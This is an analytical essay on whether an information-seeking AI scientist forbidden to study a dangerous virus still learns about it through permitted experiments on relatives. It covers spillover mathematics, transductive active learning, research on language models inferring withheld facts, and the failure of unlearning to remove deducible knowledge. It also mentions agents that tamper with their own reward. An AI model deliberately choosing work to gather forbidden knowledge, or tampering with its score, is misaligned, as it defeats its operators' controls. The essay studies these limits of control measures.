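# How permitted research by an information-seeking AI reveals forbidden knowledge, and whether masking can remove the incentive

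## What is an information-gain reward, and what does it mean to forbid a domain?

Suppose a laboratory uses an AI system as a scientist. The system proposes experiments on viruses, revises its beliefs based on the results, and then proposes more experiments. Its operators reward it for what it learns in permitted areas of biology, so an experiment that settles an open question receives a larger reward than one that confirms what the system already believed. They forbid it to investigate how a certain dangerous virus survives outside the body, because the answer could help someone build a weapon. But they allow work on the virus's harmless relatives. Related viruses tend to share biological mechanisms, so findings about the harmless ones are evidence about the dangerous one, and the system can learn a good deal about the forbidden virus without experimenting on it.

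*Towards Information-Seeking Agents* (Bachman, 2016) traces discussion of information-seeking machines back to at least 1991, and describes training neural networks to reduce their uncertainty by looking for information. The reward in the virus case is an idealised form of what such machines pursue. Whatever rewards current research systems use, the idealised form is useful because one can calculate with it.

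### Measuring what an experiment teaches

The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy. For an unknown X that takes the value x with probability p(x), it is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

and its unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a fair die log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, because someone who guesses heads is already mostly right. (The figures for coins, dice and viruses, here and below, are own working.)

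*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016), a thesis that implements several theoretical agents in software, defines the information gain from an observation as the entropy of the agent's beliefs before the observation minus their entropy afterward. For example, if someone rolls a die out of sight and announces that the number is even, the possible results drop from six to three and the entropy falls from 2.58 bits to 1.58, so the information gain is 1 bit.

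An agent that is still choosing its experiment does not know the result, so it has to average over the results it considers possible. If it asks "is it a six?" about a die roll, a yes has probability 1/6 and removes all 2.58 bits of uncertainty, while a no has probability 5/6 and removes 0.26. The average is 0.65 bits, so an agent that maximises expected gain would rather ask whether the number is even. The agent can forecast its own learning because, as Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) explain in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a Bayesian agent (one that revises its probabilities by Bayes' rule) can predict that it will change its mind, but not in which direction. If it could predict the direction, it would have changed its mind already.

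When information gain is defined as the drop in entropy, it can be negative, because a single result can leave the agent less certain than before. If an agent is 90% sure of a hypothesis and a result lowers that to 50%, its entropy rises from 0.47 bits to 1 bit, a gain of −0.53 bits, even though it has plainly learnt something. Many authors therefore score each result by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new beliefs lie from the old ones. The divergence is 0.74 bits here and is never negative, a property that *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) uses repeatedly in its proofs. Averaged over all possible results, the two scores are equal, so the choice makes no difference to an agent that plans by expected gain.

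That common average has a name of its own, mutual information:

I(A;B) = H(A) − H(A|B),

where H(A|B) is the entropy that A still has, on average, once B is known. Mutual information is symmetric, in that B tells as much about A as A tells about B, and it is zero exactly when the two are independent.

In the virus case, let P be the permitted question of whether a certain shell protein helps the harmless virus survive outside the body. Let F be the forbidden question of whether the matching protein does the same for the dangerous relative. The agent starts at 50% on each, but gives a 90% probability to the two answers being the same. Let Y be the outcome of an experiment on the harmless virus that settles P. Then I(P;Y) is 1 bit. The experiment also moves the agent's belief about F from 50% to either 90% or 10%, which lowers the entropy of F from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so I(F;Y) is 0.53 bits.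 The spillover is this information about F that comes from an experiment on a permitted question.

One more identity keeps the accounts straight, the chain rule:

I(P,F;Y) = I(P;Y) + I(F;Y|P).

The information Y gives about P and F together equals the information it gives about P plus the information it would still give about F to someone who already knew P. In the example this is 1 + 0 bits, because Y adds nothing about F once P is known. Starting with F instead gives 0.53 + 0.47, which is also 1. Adding I(P;Y) and I(F;Y) gives 1.53 bits, which is too high because an experiment with two possible results cannot yield more than one bit. The sum counts the shared 0.53 twice, so a reward defined this way would give double credit for information common to both domains.

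### Knowledge-seeking agents

The purest version of an information-gain reward comes from the theory of reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error to collect reward. Such an agent normally has to divide its time between exploiting what it knows and exploring for something better. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) points out that exploring gives up immediate reward and can lead the agent into traps from which it never recovers. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) removes the conflict between exploiting and exploring by removing the outside reward. The agent's only goal is to explore its world, and it needs no teacher to score it.

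In an interview that Muehlhauser (2013) published as *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau gave a further reason for interest in such agents. An agent that maximises a score may find a way to tamper with the score. Orseau argued that an agent can't fake knowledge in this way, because it would already know whatever it had planted in its surroundings and would learn nothing by finding it again. If he is right, the agent can get more reward only by learning more. That is useful for research, but it is a problem when there are things the agent should not find out.

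The two main versions of the agent differ in how they treat chance. Both hold a set of hypotheses ν about how the world works, give each a weight w(ν) for how credible it is, and combine them into one prediction, ξ(e) = Σ w(ν) ν(e), the probability of seeing the result e. Aslanides observes that a result can be unpredictable because the agent does not know which hypothesis is true (uncertainty) or because the true hypothesis describes a random process (noise).

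The entropy-seeking agent ignores the difference. Its reward for a result is −log₂ ξ(e), which is large when the result was improbable, and so it goes wherever its predictions have the highest entropy. The information-seeking agent, which Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) introduced in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, maximises the expected information gain about which hypothesis is true. Aslanides works this out as the weighted average of the divergence between each hypothesis's prediction and the blended one. If every hypothesis predicts the same thing, the average is zero, however random that thing may be. The same quantity can be rearranged (own working) as

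expected information gain = H(ξ) − Σ w(ν) H(ν),

that is, the entropy of the agent's prediction minus the part which is mere noise. The entropy-seeking agent collects the first term and never subtracts the second.

If both agents watch a detuned television that shows one of 256 equally likely patterns at each glance, every glance is worth 8 bits to the entropy-seeker and nothing to the information-seeker, while the experiment on the harmless virus is worth 1 bit to each (own working). The entropy-seeker therefore keeps watching the television, possibly forever. Orseau conceded this about his 2011 design. Aslanides reproduced the failure in a small simulated grid with a source of noise, where the entropy-seeking agents fixated on the noise and stopped exploring, while the information-seeking agent explored as usual. This problem disappears when nothing is random, because the noise term is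 then zero. Leike and Hutter (2015) report in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* that in deterministic computable worlds each agent's behaviour converges to the optimum for its own goal. Laboratories are not deterministic, since every instrument has measurement error, so only the information-seeking agent is a sensible model of a scientist.

Orseau and colleagues also showed that this agent learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take, which an ordinary Bayesian reward-seeker generally does not, according to Leike and Hutter. The theorem concerns an agent that is free to try anything, and so can explore wherever it still has much to learn. It therefore does not prove that a ban on experiments is useless. Under a ban, the agent may never try an action that would have taught it a great deal, and how well it can predict that action's result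 then depends on how much the permitted results reveal.

An agent that values information has every reason to enter a forbidden field of research, which is full of unanswered questions, and this is why one might restrict it from outside. Orseau and colleagues found that such an agent avoids inescapable traps without outside restriction, which is some reassurance about its survival but not about whether it will stay out of a forbidden field. Work by Cohen and colleagues on reward-seeking agents also gives reason for outside control. They consider an agent that explores enough to end up acting optimally in any computable world, and make the mild-looking assumption that no course of action brings near-perfect reward forever. They prove that, for any given event, including the agent's own destruction, the agent must eventually either cause it or lose the ability to cause it. They propose handing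 exploration over to a mentor, and banning a domain is a cruder remedy for a similar worry.

### Why one model covers every field

Spillover requires an agent whose beliefs about P and F are connected. A Bayesian agent's beliefs are connected by construction, because each hypothesis describes the whole world, including both P and F. After a result e, the agent updates the weight w(ν) of each hypothesis ν by Bayes' rule, w(ν|e) = w(ν) ν(e) / ξ(e). Two yes-or-no questions give four hypotheses, one for each combination of answers.

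| The protein helps | Weight at the start | Weight after a "yes" for the harmless virus |
|---|---|---|
| both viruses | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| only the harmless one | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| only the dangerous one | 0.05 | 0 |
| neither | 0.45 | 0 |

The experiment rules out the last two rows, so the probabilities of the first two rise until they total 100%, and the agent now gives 90% to the protein helping the dangerous virus. The agent's belief about F is just the sum of the probabilities of the rows in which F is true, so there was no separate step of reasoning about F that a designer could find and switch off.

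An agent could instead be built so that learning about one thing doesn't change its beliefs about others. Aslanides tried two kinds of world model on a maze in which one tile holds a dispenser of reward. In the first, the agent knows that there is exactly one dispenser, so finding it rules out every other location. In the second, the agent holds a separate belief about each tile, so it keeps searching the others even after it finds the dispenser. Aslanides had a practical reason for using the second model, since a list of every possible six-by-six maze with only two kinds of tile would contain about 70 billion hypotheses. An AI scientist with separate beliefs about each virus would have no spillover, but it would have to study every virus from scratch. That would be a serious drawback for the operators in the opening case, who want an AI scientist largely because it can apply what it learns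 about one organism to the next.

### Where a prohibition can act

The agent repeatedly picks an experiment, sees the outcome, updates its world model and receives a reward. A restriction can apply to the choice of experiment, the update or the reward.

A query mask limits which experiments the agent may choose, for example by ruling out experiments on the dangerous virus. This is the most natural reading of "forbidden" and the easiest to enforce, because someone can inspect a list of proposed experiments. The mask doesn't change what the agent believes or how it is rewarded.

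A reward mask changes the reward to I(P;Y), the agent's gain on the permitted question, with nothing added for what it learns about F. The operators in the opening case reward what the system "learns in permitted biology". They may think this is already a reward mask, but it is one only if the phrase means what the system learns *about permitted questions*. If it means everything the system learns *from permitted experiments*, information about the dangerous virus also counts toward the score, as long as it comes from a permitted experiment.

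The most drastic measure is a model mask, which keeps the forbidden domain F out of the agent's world model, so the agent has no beliefs about F to update. Some writers call this epistemic exclusion. Operators can combine the masks, and an agent under only a query mask is in a very different position from an agent under all of them.

To judge what a mask achieves, we need to distinguish two ways an agent may come to know F. The agent has an incentive to learn F if learning it raises its reward, either directly or by helping it earn reward elsewhere. It learns F as a side effect if it gains the knowledge without such an incentive. Suppose the agent can choose between two permitted experiments that are equally informative about the harmless virus, in every respect that could matter to its later work on permitted questions, but one reveals more about the dangerous virus. If the agent reliably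 picks the more revealing experiment, it has an incentive to learn F. If it is indifferent between the two, it may still end up with forbidden knowledge, but only as a side effect.

So there are two claims to test. The first is that experiments on permitted questions yield an appreciable amount of information about forbidden ones, so that I(F;Y) is well above zero. For given beliefs and a given experiment, this spillover is the same whatever the operators reward. The second claim is that the agent may prefer work that produces spillover, choosing permitted experiments partly for what they reveal about F. This does depend on the reward, and it can be false even when the first claim is true.

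## How much can permitted experiments reveal about a forbidden question?

In the virus example, an experiment on the harmless relative yielded 0.53 bits of information about the dangerous one. That figure comes from two yes-or-no questions and an experiment that settles one of them outright. Many laboratory questions are about quantities, and measurements contain errors, so a more realistic example needs to include both quantities and errors.

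Let P now be how long the harmless virus survives outside the body, and F how long the dangerous one does. Measure both in standard deviations from what the agent expects, so that it starts with a best guess of 0 and a variance of 1 for each, and let its beliefs follow the normal distribution (the bell curve). The correlation between P and F is 0.6. A permitted experiment Y measures P with a random error whose variance is 0.25. (The figures for this example, and for the ten facts further down, are own working.)

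The entropy of a normal distribution rises with the logarithm of its variance, so the information gain takes a simple form:

information gain = ½ log₂(variance before / variance after)

An experiment that cuts the variance to a quarter therefore gives one bit. An outcome removes a share of the unknown's variance equal to the squared correlation between the two. Y has a variance of 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, so its squared correlation with the permitted unknown P is 1/1.25 = 0.8. That leaves P with a variance of 0.2, and I(P;Y) = ½ log₂ 5 = 1.16 bits. The squared correlation of Y with the forbidden unknown F is 0.6²/1.25 = 0.288, which leaves F with a variance of 0.712, and I(F;Y) = ½ log₂(1/0.712) = 0.245 bits. The agent therefore learns about a fifth as much about F as about P.

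If the agent repeats the experiment n times and averages the results, the error variance falls to 0.25/n.

| Repeats | Bits about P | Bits about F | Variance of F that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.16 | 0.245 | 71.2% |
| 4 | 2.04 | 0.298 | 66.1% |
| 10 | 2.68 | 0.312 | 64.9% |
| 100 | 4.32 | 0.321 | 64.1% |
| unlimited | unlimited | 0.322 | 64.0% |

Experiments on the harmless virus can determine P as precisely as anyone likes, but they can reveal at most 0.32 bits about F. This is because F = 0.6P + 0.8U, where U is whatever makes the dangerous virus different from its harmless relative and is independent of P. The experiments provide no information about U, which accounts for 0.8² = 64% of the variance in F.

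Limiting repeats would do little here, because the first experiment already yields three-quarters of the total possible spillover. How much harm 0.32 bits can do depends on how someone would use F. If a person only wants to know whether the dangerous virus survives longer than expected, perfect knowledge of P raises the chance of a correct guess from 50% to 70%. Someone who needs the exact survival time gains much less, since the standard deviation only falls from 1 to 0.8.

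### Small leaks can combine

The agent can learn more about F when the permitted domain holds many different facts. Suppose there are ten, independent of one another and each with a correlation of 0.3 with F, and the agent can learn any of them exactly. Learning one fact removes 0.3² = 9% of the variance of F and yields 0.068 bits about F. A reviewer who looked at that experiment alone would probably approve it. But learning all ten removes 90% of the variance and yields ½ log₂ 10 = 1.66 bits, more than twice the 0.68 bits found by adding up the ten separate leaks.

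Together, the facts reveal more than the sum of what each reveals alone, because each removes the same amount of variance from a shrinking remainder. The first removes 9 percentage points out of 100, while the tenth removes 9 of the remaining 19 and provides 0.46 bits, almost seven times as much as the first. Until the agent knows the other nine facts, they act as noise that hides the link between the tenth and F. An eleventh fact of the same kind would leave 1% of the variance and bring the total to 3.32 bits.

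Adding up the separate leaks can also overestimate the total. If the ten facts had a correlation of 0.5 with one another, they would largely repeat each other and together yield only 0.13 bits. So neither a cap on each experiment nor a running total of separate leaks limits what the agent ends up knowing. Whoever sets a limit has to calculate the information that all the results carry jointly.

*Transductive Active Learning* (Hübotter, Treven and colleagues, 2024) derives the same effect for two uncorrelated normal variables and shows that the sum of their separate contributions can be an arbitrarily small fraction of what they reveal together. It also gives an example in which the separate contributions are exactly zero. To adapt that example to viruses, suppose that two proteins each come in two forms, all four combinations are equally likely, and the dangerous virus survives drying if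 and only if the two forms differ. Learning the form of either protein alone leaves the probability of survival at 50%, but learning both settles the question, which is a full bit of information. A reviewer who approved each experiment because its own spillover was zero would therefore let the AI learn the forbidden answer.

This extreme case can arise only when the unknowns are not jointly normal. Hübotter and colleagues prove that when everything is jointly normal, any set of experiments that reveals something about the target must include at least one that does so by itself. A reviewer would then see some warning, though it could be very faint.

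### A theory of learning about places one cannot sample

Hübotter and colleagues' broader aim is to help a learner predict what it can't observe. For instance, an engineer tuning a quadcopter's controller needs to know whether an untried setting would crash the quadcopter, preferably without testing it. They call the general problem transductive active learning. "Active" means that the learner chooses its own data, and "transductive" is the statistician Vladimir Vapnik's term for making the particular predictions one needs without first learning a general rule.

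The learner must predict an unknown function f in a target space A, but it may measure f only in a sample space S. A may lie partly or wholly outside S. In each round, the learner picks a point in S, takes a noisy measurement of f there, and updates its beliefs about f. The main selection rule picks the point expected to give the most information about f in A, given the data so far. A second rule minimises the total remaining variance in A.

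For an AI scientist under a query mask, S is the set of permitted questions and A is the forbidden domain. The same mathematics applies, even though Hübotter and colleagues want the learner to find out about A and the AI scientist's operators would want to prevent that.

The learner's beliefs about f form a Gaussian process, which means that the values of f at any finite set of points are jointly normal under those beliefs. A function called the kernel gives the covariance between the values at any two points. The virus example is a Gaussian process with two points, P in S and F in A.

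The theory needs two quantities. The irreducible uncertainty of a point x is the variance that f(x) would still have if the learner knew f everywhere in S:

η²(x) = Var[f(x) | f in S]

No amount of permitted work can bring the variance below this floor, which is zero for every point inside S and typically positive outside. The floor is 0.64 in the virus example and 0.10 with the ten facts. It never rises when S grows, so operators who approve questions one at a time can only lower it or leave it unchanged. With the ten facts, each approval would lower it by another 0.09.

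The information capacity γ(n) is the most that any n measurements in S could reveal about f in A. In the virus example, it is 0.245 bits for one measurement and 0.312 bits for ten (third column of the table). It can't exceed the most that n measurements could reveal about the permitted questions themselves, because the learner finds out about A only through S.

The central theorem then bounds the variance that remains at any target point x after n measurements:

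σₙ²(x) ≤ η²(x) + C · γ(n)/√n

The first term on the right is the floor, and the second is the part that further measurements can remove. The constant C does not depend on n. As long as the capacity grows more slowly than √n, the second term shrinks towards zero, and the learner ends up knowing as much about A as S can reveal. Hübotter and colleagues list several common kernels for which this happens. It happens with any kernel if the domain is finite, because the capacity then grows no faster than the logarithm of n.

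The theorem applies only when the learner already knows the kernel, and therefore how strongly each pair of questions is related. A real research system would have to estimate this. The measurement noise must be normal, independent from one measurement to the next, and of known size. The learner must also choose its measurements by one of the two rules above.

The last condition is diminishing returns, or submodularity, which requires that a measurement never be worth more after other measurements than before them. It makes choosing one measurement at a time safe, since a learner that does so collects at least 63% of the information in the best possible set of the same size. The ten facts violate this condition because the tenth is worth more than the first. For the information-gain rule, the condition holds exactly when A includes all of S, but it can fail in the case that matters here,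 where the target lies outside S. Hübotter and colleagues measure such failures with task complexity, the largest ratio of the latest gain to any earlier one, which loosens their bound on how much the next measurement can still reveal. For the ten facts it is 6.8 (own working). In the two-protein example the ratio is undefined because the first measurement has no expected gain, so a learner that looks only one step ahead has no reason to start.

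The bound is also a poor guide to how fast the variance falls. The proof gives a weaker bound than the theorem states, with the total capacity for learning about the permitted questions in place of γ(n). *Active Few-Shot Fine-Tuning* (Hübotter, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) states this weaker form for the case where A includes all of S. With the constant from the proof, the bound for the virus example falls below F's starting variance only after about 3,600 repeats (own working), but the actual variance is almost at the floor after ten. The slow √n rate therefore doesn't mean that operators have plenty of time.

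Lower variance makes the agent more confident, but not necessarily more accurate. A second theorem bounds the agent's error when the true function is fixed and regular enough to suit the kernel. With high probability, the error of the agent's best prediction is at most the square root of the floor plus a shrinking term, all multiplied by a factor that grows slowly with the amount of data. So an agent with a suitable kernel gains real knowledge of the forbidden domain, but one whose kernel assumes connections that don't exist may become confident in wrong predictions.

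In the quadcopter experiments, a simulated craft had to stay at least half a metre above the ground while a learner tuned its controller. The learner could try a new setting only if it had inferred from permitted trials that the setting was safe. In 25 runs with different random conditions, the craft never broke the height limit. A standard method that did not enforce safety broke it 1.6 times on average in its first 50 trials.

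### How far information travels

The kernel determines how much a measurement reveals about distant points. Hübotter and colleagues compared two kernels on a simulated square map of 2,500 points. The Gaussian kernel describes functions that vary very smoothly, and the Laplace kernel describes functions that are continuous but jagged. For each kernel, they plotted the information-gain learner's first 25 measurements, once with the target region inside the sample space and once with it outside.

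When the learner could sample the target itself, it took no measurements outside the target under the rough kernel, because they would have added nothing. Under the smooth kernel it did sample outside, since how a smooth function bends in one place carries information about its values elsewhere. When the target was off limits, measurements outside it were informative under both kernels, so roughness reduced what they revealed about the target but didn't eliminate it.

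The choice between a Laplace and a Gaussian kernel can make a large difference (own working). Suppose a function on a line has a forbidden point at a distance of 2 from the permitted ones, and both kernels have a length scale of 1. The correlation across that distance is 0.135 under both kernels, so a single exact measurement leaves 98% of the variance at the forbidden point. If the agent instead takes ten exact measurements packed closely together at the permitted end, 98% still remains under the Laplace kernel, because only the nearest measurement matters. Less than 1% remains under the Gaussian kernel, because the ten measurements together fix the slope, the curvature and the higher derivatives, which determine the function much further out.

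Statisticians call the protection that the rough kernel offers the "no-empty-ball" property. If a kernel has it, the uncertainty at a point can vanish only if measurements come arbitrarily close to that point. *Pointwise consistency of the kriging predictor with known mean and covariance functions* (2009), a paper on the form of Gaussian-process prediction that geologists call kriging, shows that the Gaussian kernel lacks the property and that related, rougher exponential kernels have it. *Relaxed Gaussian process interpolation* (2022) notes that, as a consequence, the variance under a kernel with the property stays above some positive level at every point that the measurements do not approach.

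Suppose operators forbid experiments on both the dangerous virus and its closest relatives, to leave a gap around the secret. The gap guarantees that some uncertainty will remain if survival time varies irregularly from virus to virus, but it may not if survival time varies as smoothly as the Gaussian kernel assumes.

The smooth case is less alarming than the calculation suggests, because noise may keep any real laboratory from reaching the floor even if it is zero in principle. Ten measurements packed closely together have nearly identical true values, and the information about distant points lies in the tiny differences between them, which even a small measurement error would swamp. *Why not to use the Gaussian kernel* (2026) describes this kernel's covariance matrix as extremely ill-conditioned, meaning that small errors in the data can produce very large errors in the result. The same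 problem makes the constant C grow as the permitted measurements become closer to duplicates of one another.

A gap can also fail to stop a learner from inferring what lies beyond it when the function repeats itself. In another experiment, Hübotter and colleagues gave the learner a wave-like function with three safe humps. It initially knew only two of them, and an unsafe stretch separated these from the third. SafeOpt, a standard method that extends its safe region outward from points it already trusts, did not find the third hump in 100 measurements. The information-gain learner did, because the wave-like shape was built into its kernel, which let it infer that the third hump was safe without crossing the unsafe stretch. Similarly, studying one organism can reveal information about another that shares a mechanism with it, however distantly the two are related.

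### Agents with other aims

The learner in the theorem picks each permitted measurement for what it reveals about A, as an AI scientist would if it were trying to learn the forbidden facts. An agent with a different aim has the same floor, since the floor depends only on S and the agent's beliefs, but it may approach the floor slowly or never reach it.

The example with P and F has only one permitted question, so any agent that keeps studying P ends up at 64%, whatever its motive. With the ten facts, the agent's aim matters more. An agent that studies only five of them, because the other five have no bearing on its work, stops with 55% of F's variance remaining and 0.43 bits of spillover, a quarter of what an agent aiming at F would collect (own working). But an agent that resolves every permitted question will reach the floor even if it has no interest in F, because the floor is defined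 by complete knowledge of S.

Hübotter and colleagues tested several less directed learners. One of them, uncertainty sampling, measures wherever its uncertainty is greatest, regardless of the target. It learned about the target more slowly than the information-gain rule did, and the gap grew as the target shrank relative to the whole domain. A forbidden domain is usually a small part of science, so an agent with general curiosity would probably learn about it much more slowly than an agent that seeks it out. Hübotter and colleagues also note that when part of the target lies outside S, a learner that measures only the part inside S never reaches the floor, because it ignores what the rest of S could reveal about the target.

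### Which secrets the floor protects

The spillover is exactly zero only if F is independent of all the permitted results taken together. If the unknowns are jointly normal, it is enough that F is uncorrelated with each permitted question. The two proteins show that checking each question separately isn't enough in general. Fields that share physics, chemistry or evolutionary history will rarely be independent in this way, and a rule that demands zero leakage from correlated fields has its own limits.

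The floor can lie anywhere between full protection and none, depending on how much of the secret consists of things that also occur in the permitted domain. Hübotter and colleagues derive this for functions that are weighted sums of a fixed number of features. Suppose the survival time of a virus is a weighted sum of three features, such as shell thickness, fat content and size. The agent can observe these features in every virus but does not know their weights. Exact measurements of survival time for three harmless viruses with suitably different features reveal all three weights. The floor is then zero, because the agent can calculate the survival time of the dangerous virus even if it combines the features in a way that no harmless virus does.

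If the dangerous virus also has a fourth feature that is absent from every permitted virus, no permitted experiment reveals that feature's weight. The floor is then the variance that the feature contributes, and if the survival time depended on it alone, the agent would learn nothing. A query mask thus protects a secret that depends on something unique to the forbidden domain, but gives little protection to one that only combines ordinary parts in a new way. Only measurements of how real fields are related can show which kind a given secret is closer to.

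## How strongly are real fields of knowledge connected?

The virus example assumed a correlation of 0.6 between the permitted and the forbidden survival time, and the spillover depends heavily on that number. If the correlation were 0.1, perfect knowledge of P would reveal only 0.007 bits about F, which operators could ignore. If it were 0.99, perfect knowledge of P would reveal 2.8 bits (own working).

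Two kinds of evidence bear on how closely real fields are related. Economists have traced how research on one disease leads to inventions for another. Computer scientists have hidden parts of human knowledge from language models to see whether the models would work them out anyway.

### From one disease to another

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) paid for 28% of American medical research in 2008. It has 27 institutes and centres, most of which cover a disease area or a part of the body, and every grant comes from one of them. The records therefore show which disease each grant was for, so one can check whether the results were confined to that disease.

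In *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019) matched NIH grants to the papers they produced, and those papers to the pharmaceutical and biotechnology patents that cite them. They used data from 1980 to 2012 and counted patents regardless of the disease or how many years had passed. Half of the patents that resulted from NIH funding were for diseases other than the one the grant had targeted. Earlier studies usually compared funding for a disease with progress on the same disease, so they missed almost half of the effect.

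A link between funding and patents could be misleading, because a promising field attracts both public money and private inventors. Azoulay and colleagues addressed this problem by using the way the NIH awards grants. Committees score the applications, and each institute funds them in order of score until its budget runs out. Applications just above the cutoff are about as good as those just below it, so a research area that happens to have many just above it receives extra money for reasons that have little to do with its promise. Using this variation in funding, they estimate that an extra $10 million for a research area leads to 2.7 additional patents, or about one for every two or three grants.

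The NIH also reviews applications as if diseases had a lot in common. Each of its roughly 180 review committees covers a scientific topic, such as cell signalling, and judges proposals from several disease areas that involve similar science.

Half of all patents is a large share, but it is spread over many diseases. If the other 26 institutes and centres shared it equally, each would have about 2% of the patents (own working). The share is presumably higher for closely related diseases and lower for distant ones. Operators who forbid one field care how much knowledge reaches that field, which may be far less than the total that leaves the original one.

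Patents are also a poor measure of what the original research revealed. A company that reads a cancer paper and patents a treatment for another disease has probably done its own experiments on that disease first, which a query mask would forbid. The patents are good evidence that findings in one field help research in another, but they don't show how many of the second field's questions those findings answer on their own.

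### Working out a withheld fact

Measuring how much one field by itself reveals about another requires a learner that knows the first field and has had no contact with the second. No human expert qualifies, but a language model can come close. A language model is a program that picks up facts as it learns to predict text. Researchers choose that text, so they can leave out a fact and then ask the model about it.

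Treutlein and colleagues (2024) did this in *Connecting the Dots*, mainly with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI models that are now several generations old. They worried that a developer might delete every mention of a dangerous fact from the training text but leave hints in other documents that a model could piece together.

In one task, researchers gave five large cities, including Paris and Tokyo, meaningless names such as "City 50337". They then trained GPT-3.5 further, or fine-tuned it, on about 25,000 short texts. Each text stated the distance or direction between a renamed city and a city with its ordinary name, and none revealed which city a new name stood for. When asked directly, the model named the right city 56% of the time. It could also use what it had inferred to choose among typical foods from neighbouring countries, assigning the correct one a probability of 57% on average.

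The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres from the hidden ones, much like the earlier plan of leaving a gap around the secret. The gap gave little protection, because exact distances to three known cities are normally enough to fix a point on the globe (own working). The researchers added some noise to the distances, but with thousands of texts per city the irreducible uncertainty must have been close to zero. The data therefore contained the answer, and any failure to name the city was due to the model's limitations.

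Another task resembled the earlier example of the two proteins. The model was trained only on whether sums of several hidden digits, each 0 or 1, were odd or even. One sum reveals nothing about any single digit, but enough different sums determine all of them. After training, GPT-3.5 gave the correct digits an average probability of 80%. A learner that was 80% sure of every digit would have gained only 0.28 of the 1 bit available about each (own working), so the model fell well short of what the data allowed. Still, it learned something from texts that a reviewer checking them one at a time would have considered harmless.

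A third task tested whether models could combine many weak hints. The researchers trained models on individual flips of biased coins, then examined the probabilities the models assigned to different biases. Distinguishing a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time, with 90% confidence, requires combining at least 122 flips. The models' probabilities correctly separated the two kinds of coin in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5 and in all 8 for GPT-4, although their absolute accuracy was not high.

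Performance got worse as the hidden structure became more complicated. GPT-3.5 could state most simple functions, such as adding 14, from examples of their inputs and outputs, but it struggled with functions that both multiply and add. When a question required it to apply one inferred function to the result of another, it beat the baseline by only 6%. Treutlein and colleagues concluded that the models of the time were unlikely to reconstruct dangerous knowledge in this way, since that would take much more complex inferences. They found that GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks they compared, which suggests that the ability grows with scale, though the two models may also differ in other ways.

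Models can infer other things that nobody has told them. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) lists findings that a model can describe a behaviour it has learned only from examples, and that models absorb more from sources whose claims fit the rest of the training text than from sources that contradict it. To favour the consistent sources, a model has to work out for itself which sources are reliable.

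### Facts that survive deletion

In the city task, researchers withheld a fact and a model inferred it. Researchers can also remove a fact from a model that already knows it, then check whether the model's remaining knowledge still implies it. Removing particular knowledge from a trained model is called unlearning. Developers want to use it to remove private data, copyrighted text and hazardous information.

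In *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024) point out that a model can unlearn that Camila Flores has a child called Wyatt Ross but retain the facts that Xavier Ross is Wyatt's father and Camila's husband. Anyone who extracts those two facts can deduce the unlearned one, at least under the family rules used in the paper. The researchers call a fact deeply unlearned only if it can't be deduced from the facts that remain.

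To test this, the researchers invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical details, and wrote 48 rules for deducing one relationship from others. They taught the facts to four models with up to 8 billion parameters (the numbers that store what a model has learned). For each of 55 family facts, they looked for minimal sets of facts to delete, with each set containing only the deletions needed to block every way of deducing the family fact. They then tried four unlearning methods and measured what share of such a set each method removed and what share of the other facts survived.

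No method kept both averages at 80% or higher on any model. Gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse to make the chosen text less likely, did best at high levels of removal. When it removed at least 80% of a minimal set to make one of the larger models forget one fact, it preserved 77% of the other facts. The damage was worst among facts close to the target. The two largest models kept more than 80% of the biographical details but only about 60% of the family relationships.

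Much of this difficulty comes from using family trees, where unusually many facts can be deduced from others. Deleting a single relationship could require deleting more than ten others. Wu and colleagues had considered using real facts from Wikipedia, but they found only a few cases in which one fact followed from others. They attribute this to gaps and errors in the databases and to the difficulty of checking what a model knows. Strict deductions may also be rarer in most fields than in genealogy.

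Real facts more often support one another than strictly imply one another. A model that has unlearned who runs a company can still make a good guess if it retains who attends the company's board meetings and signs its executive decisions. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, test for this kind of evidence in encyclopaedic knowledge. After unlearning, they question the model about related facts and keep those it affirms with reasonable confidence, using a cutoff of 1 bit of entropy over the answers "yes", "no" and "unknown". A stronger language model then judges whether the deleted fact can still be inferred. They checked this model's judgments against those of human experts.

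They found that the usual tests, which only query the deleted fact directly, overestimate how much a model has forgotten. Even related facts that the model held with low confidence could undo much of the forgetting. This fits the earlier example, in which small leaks from ten facts combined into a large one.

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, used two much larger models, with 27 and 31 billion parameters, and facts from the Harry Potter books, which the models already knew from their original training. They mapped the relationships in the books and chose 100 facts as targets. For each target, they looked for chains of other facts that support it, such as the two parent-child relationships that imply Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings. After they discarded invalid chains and chains with a link that the model did not know, about 28 chains per target remained for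 one model and 32 for the other (own calculation from their totals).

They then compared three levels of deletion: the targets alone, the targets plus every supporting fact their search found, and the targets plus a minimum cut. A minimum cut is the set of facts that breaks every chain the search found while keeping the model's total confidence in the deleted facts as low as possible. The disruption score in the table runs from 0 (chains intact) to 1 (all chains broken). The neighbouring facts are those within three steps of a target that aren't part of its support. All results are for gradient ascent.

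| Model | Facts deleted | Disruption of chains | Neighbouring answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 27 billion | targets only | 0.80 | 89% |
| Qwen, 27 billion | targets and all support found | 0.96 | 71% |
| Qwen, 27 billion | targets and minimum cut | 0.93 | 75% |
| Gemma, 31 billion | targets only | 0.55 | 89% |
| Gemma, 31 billion | targets and all support found | 1.00 | 0% |
| Gemma, 31 billion | targets and minimum cut | 0.69 | 91% |

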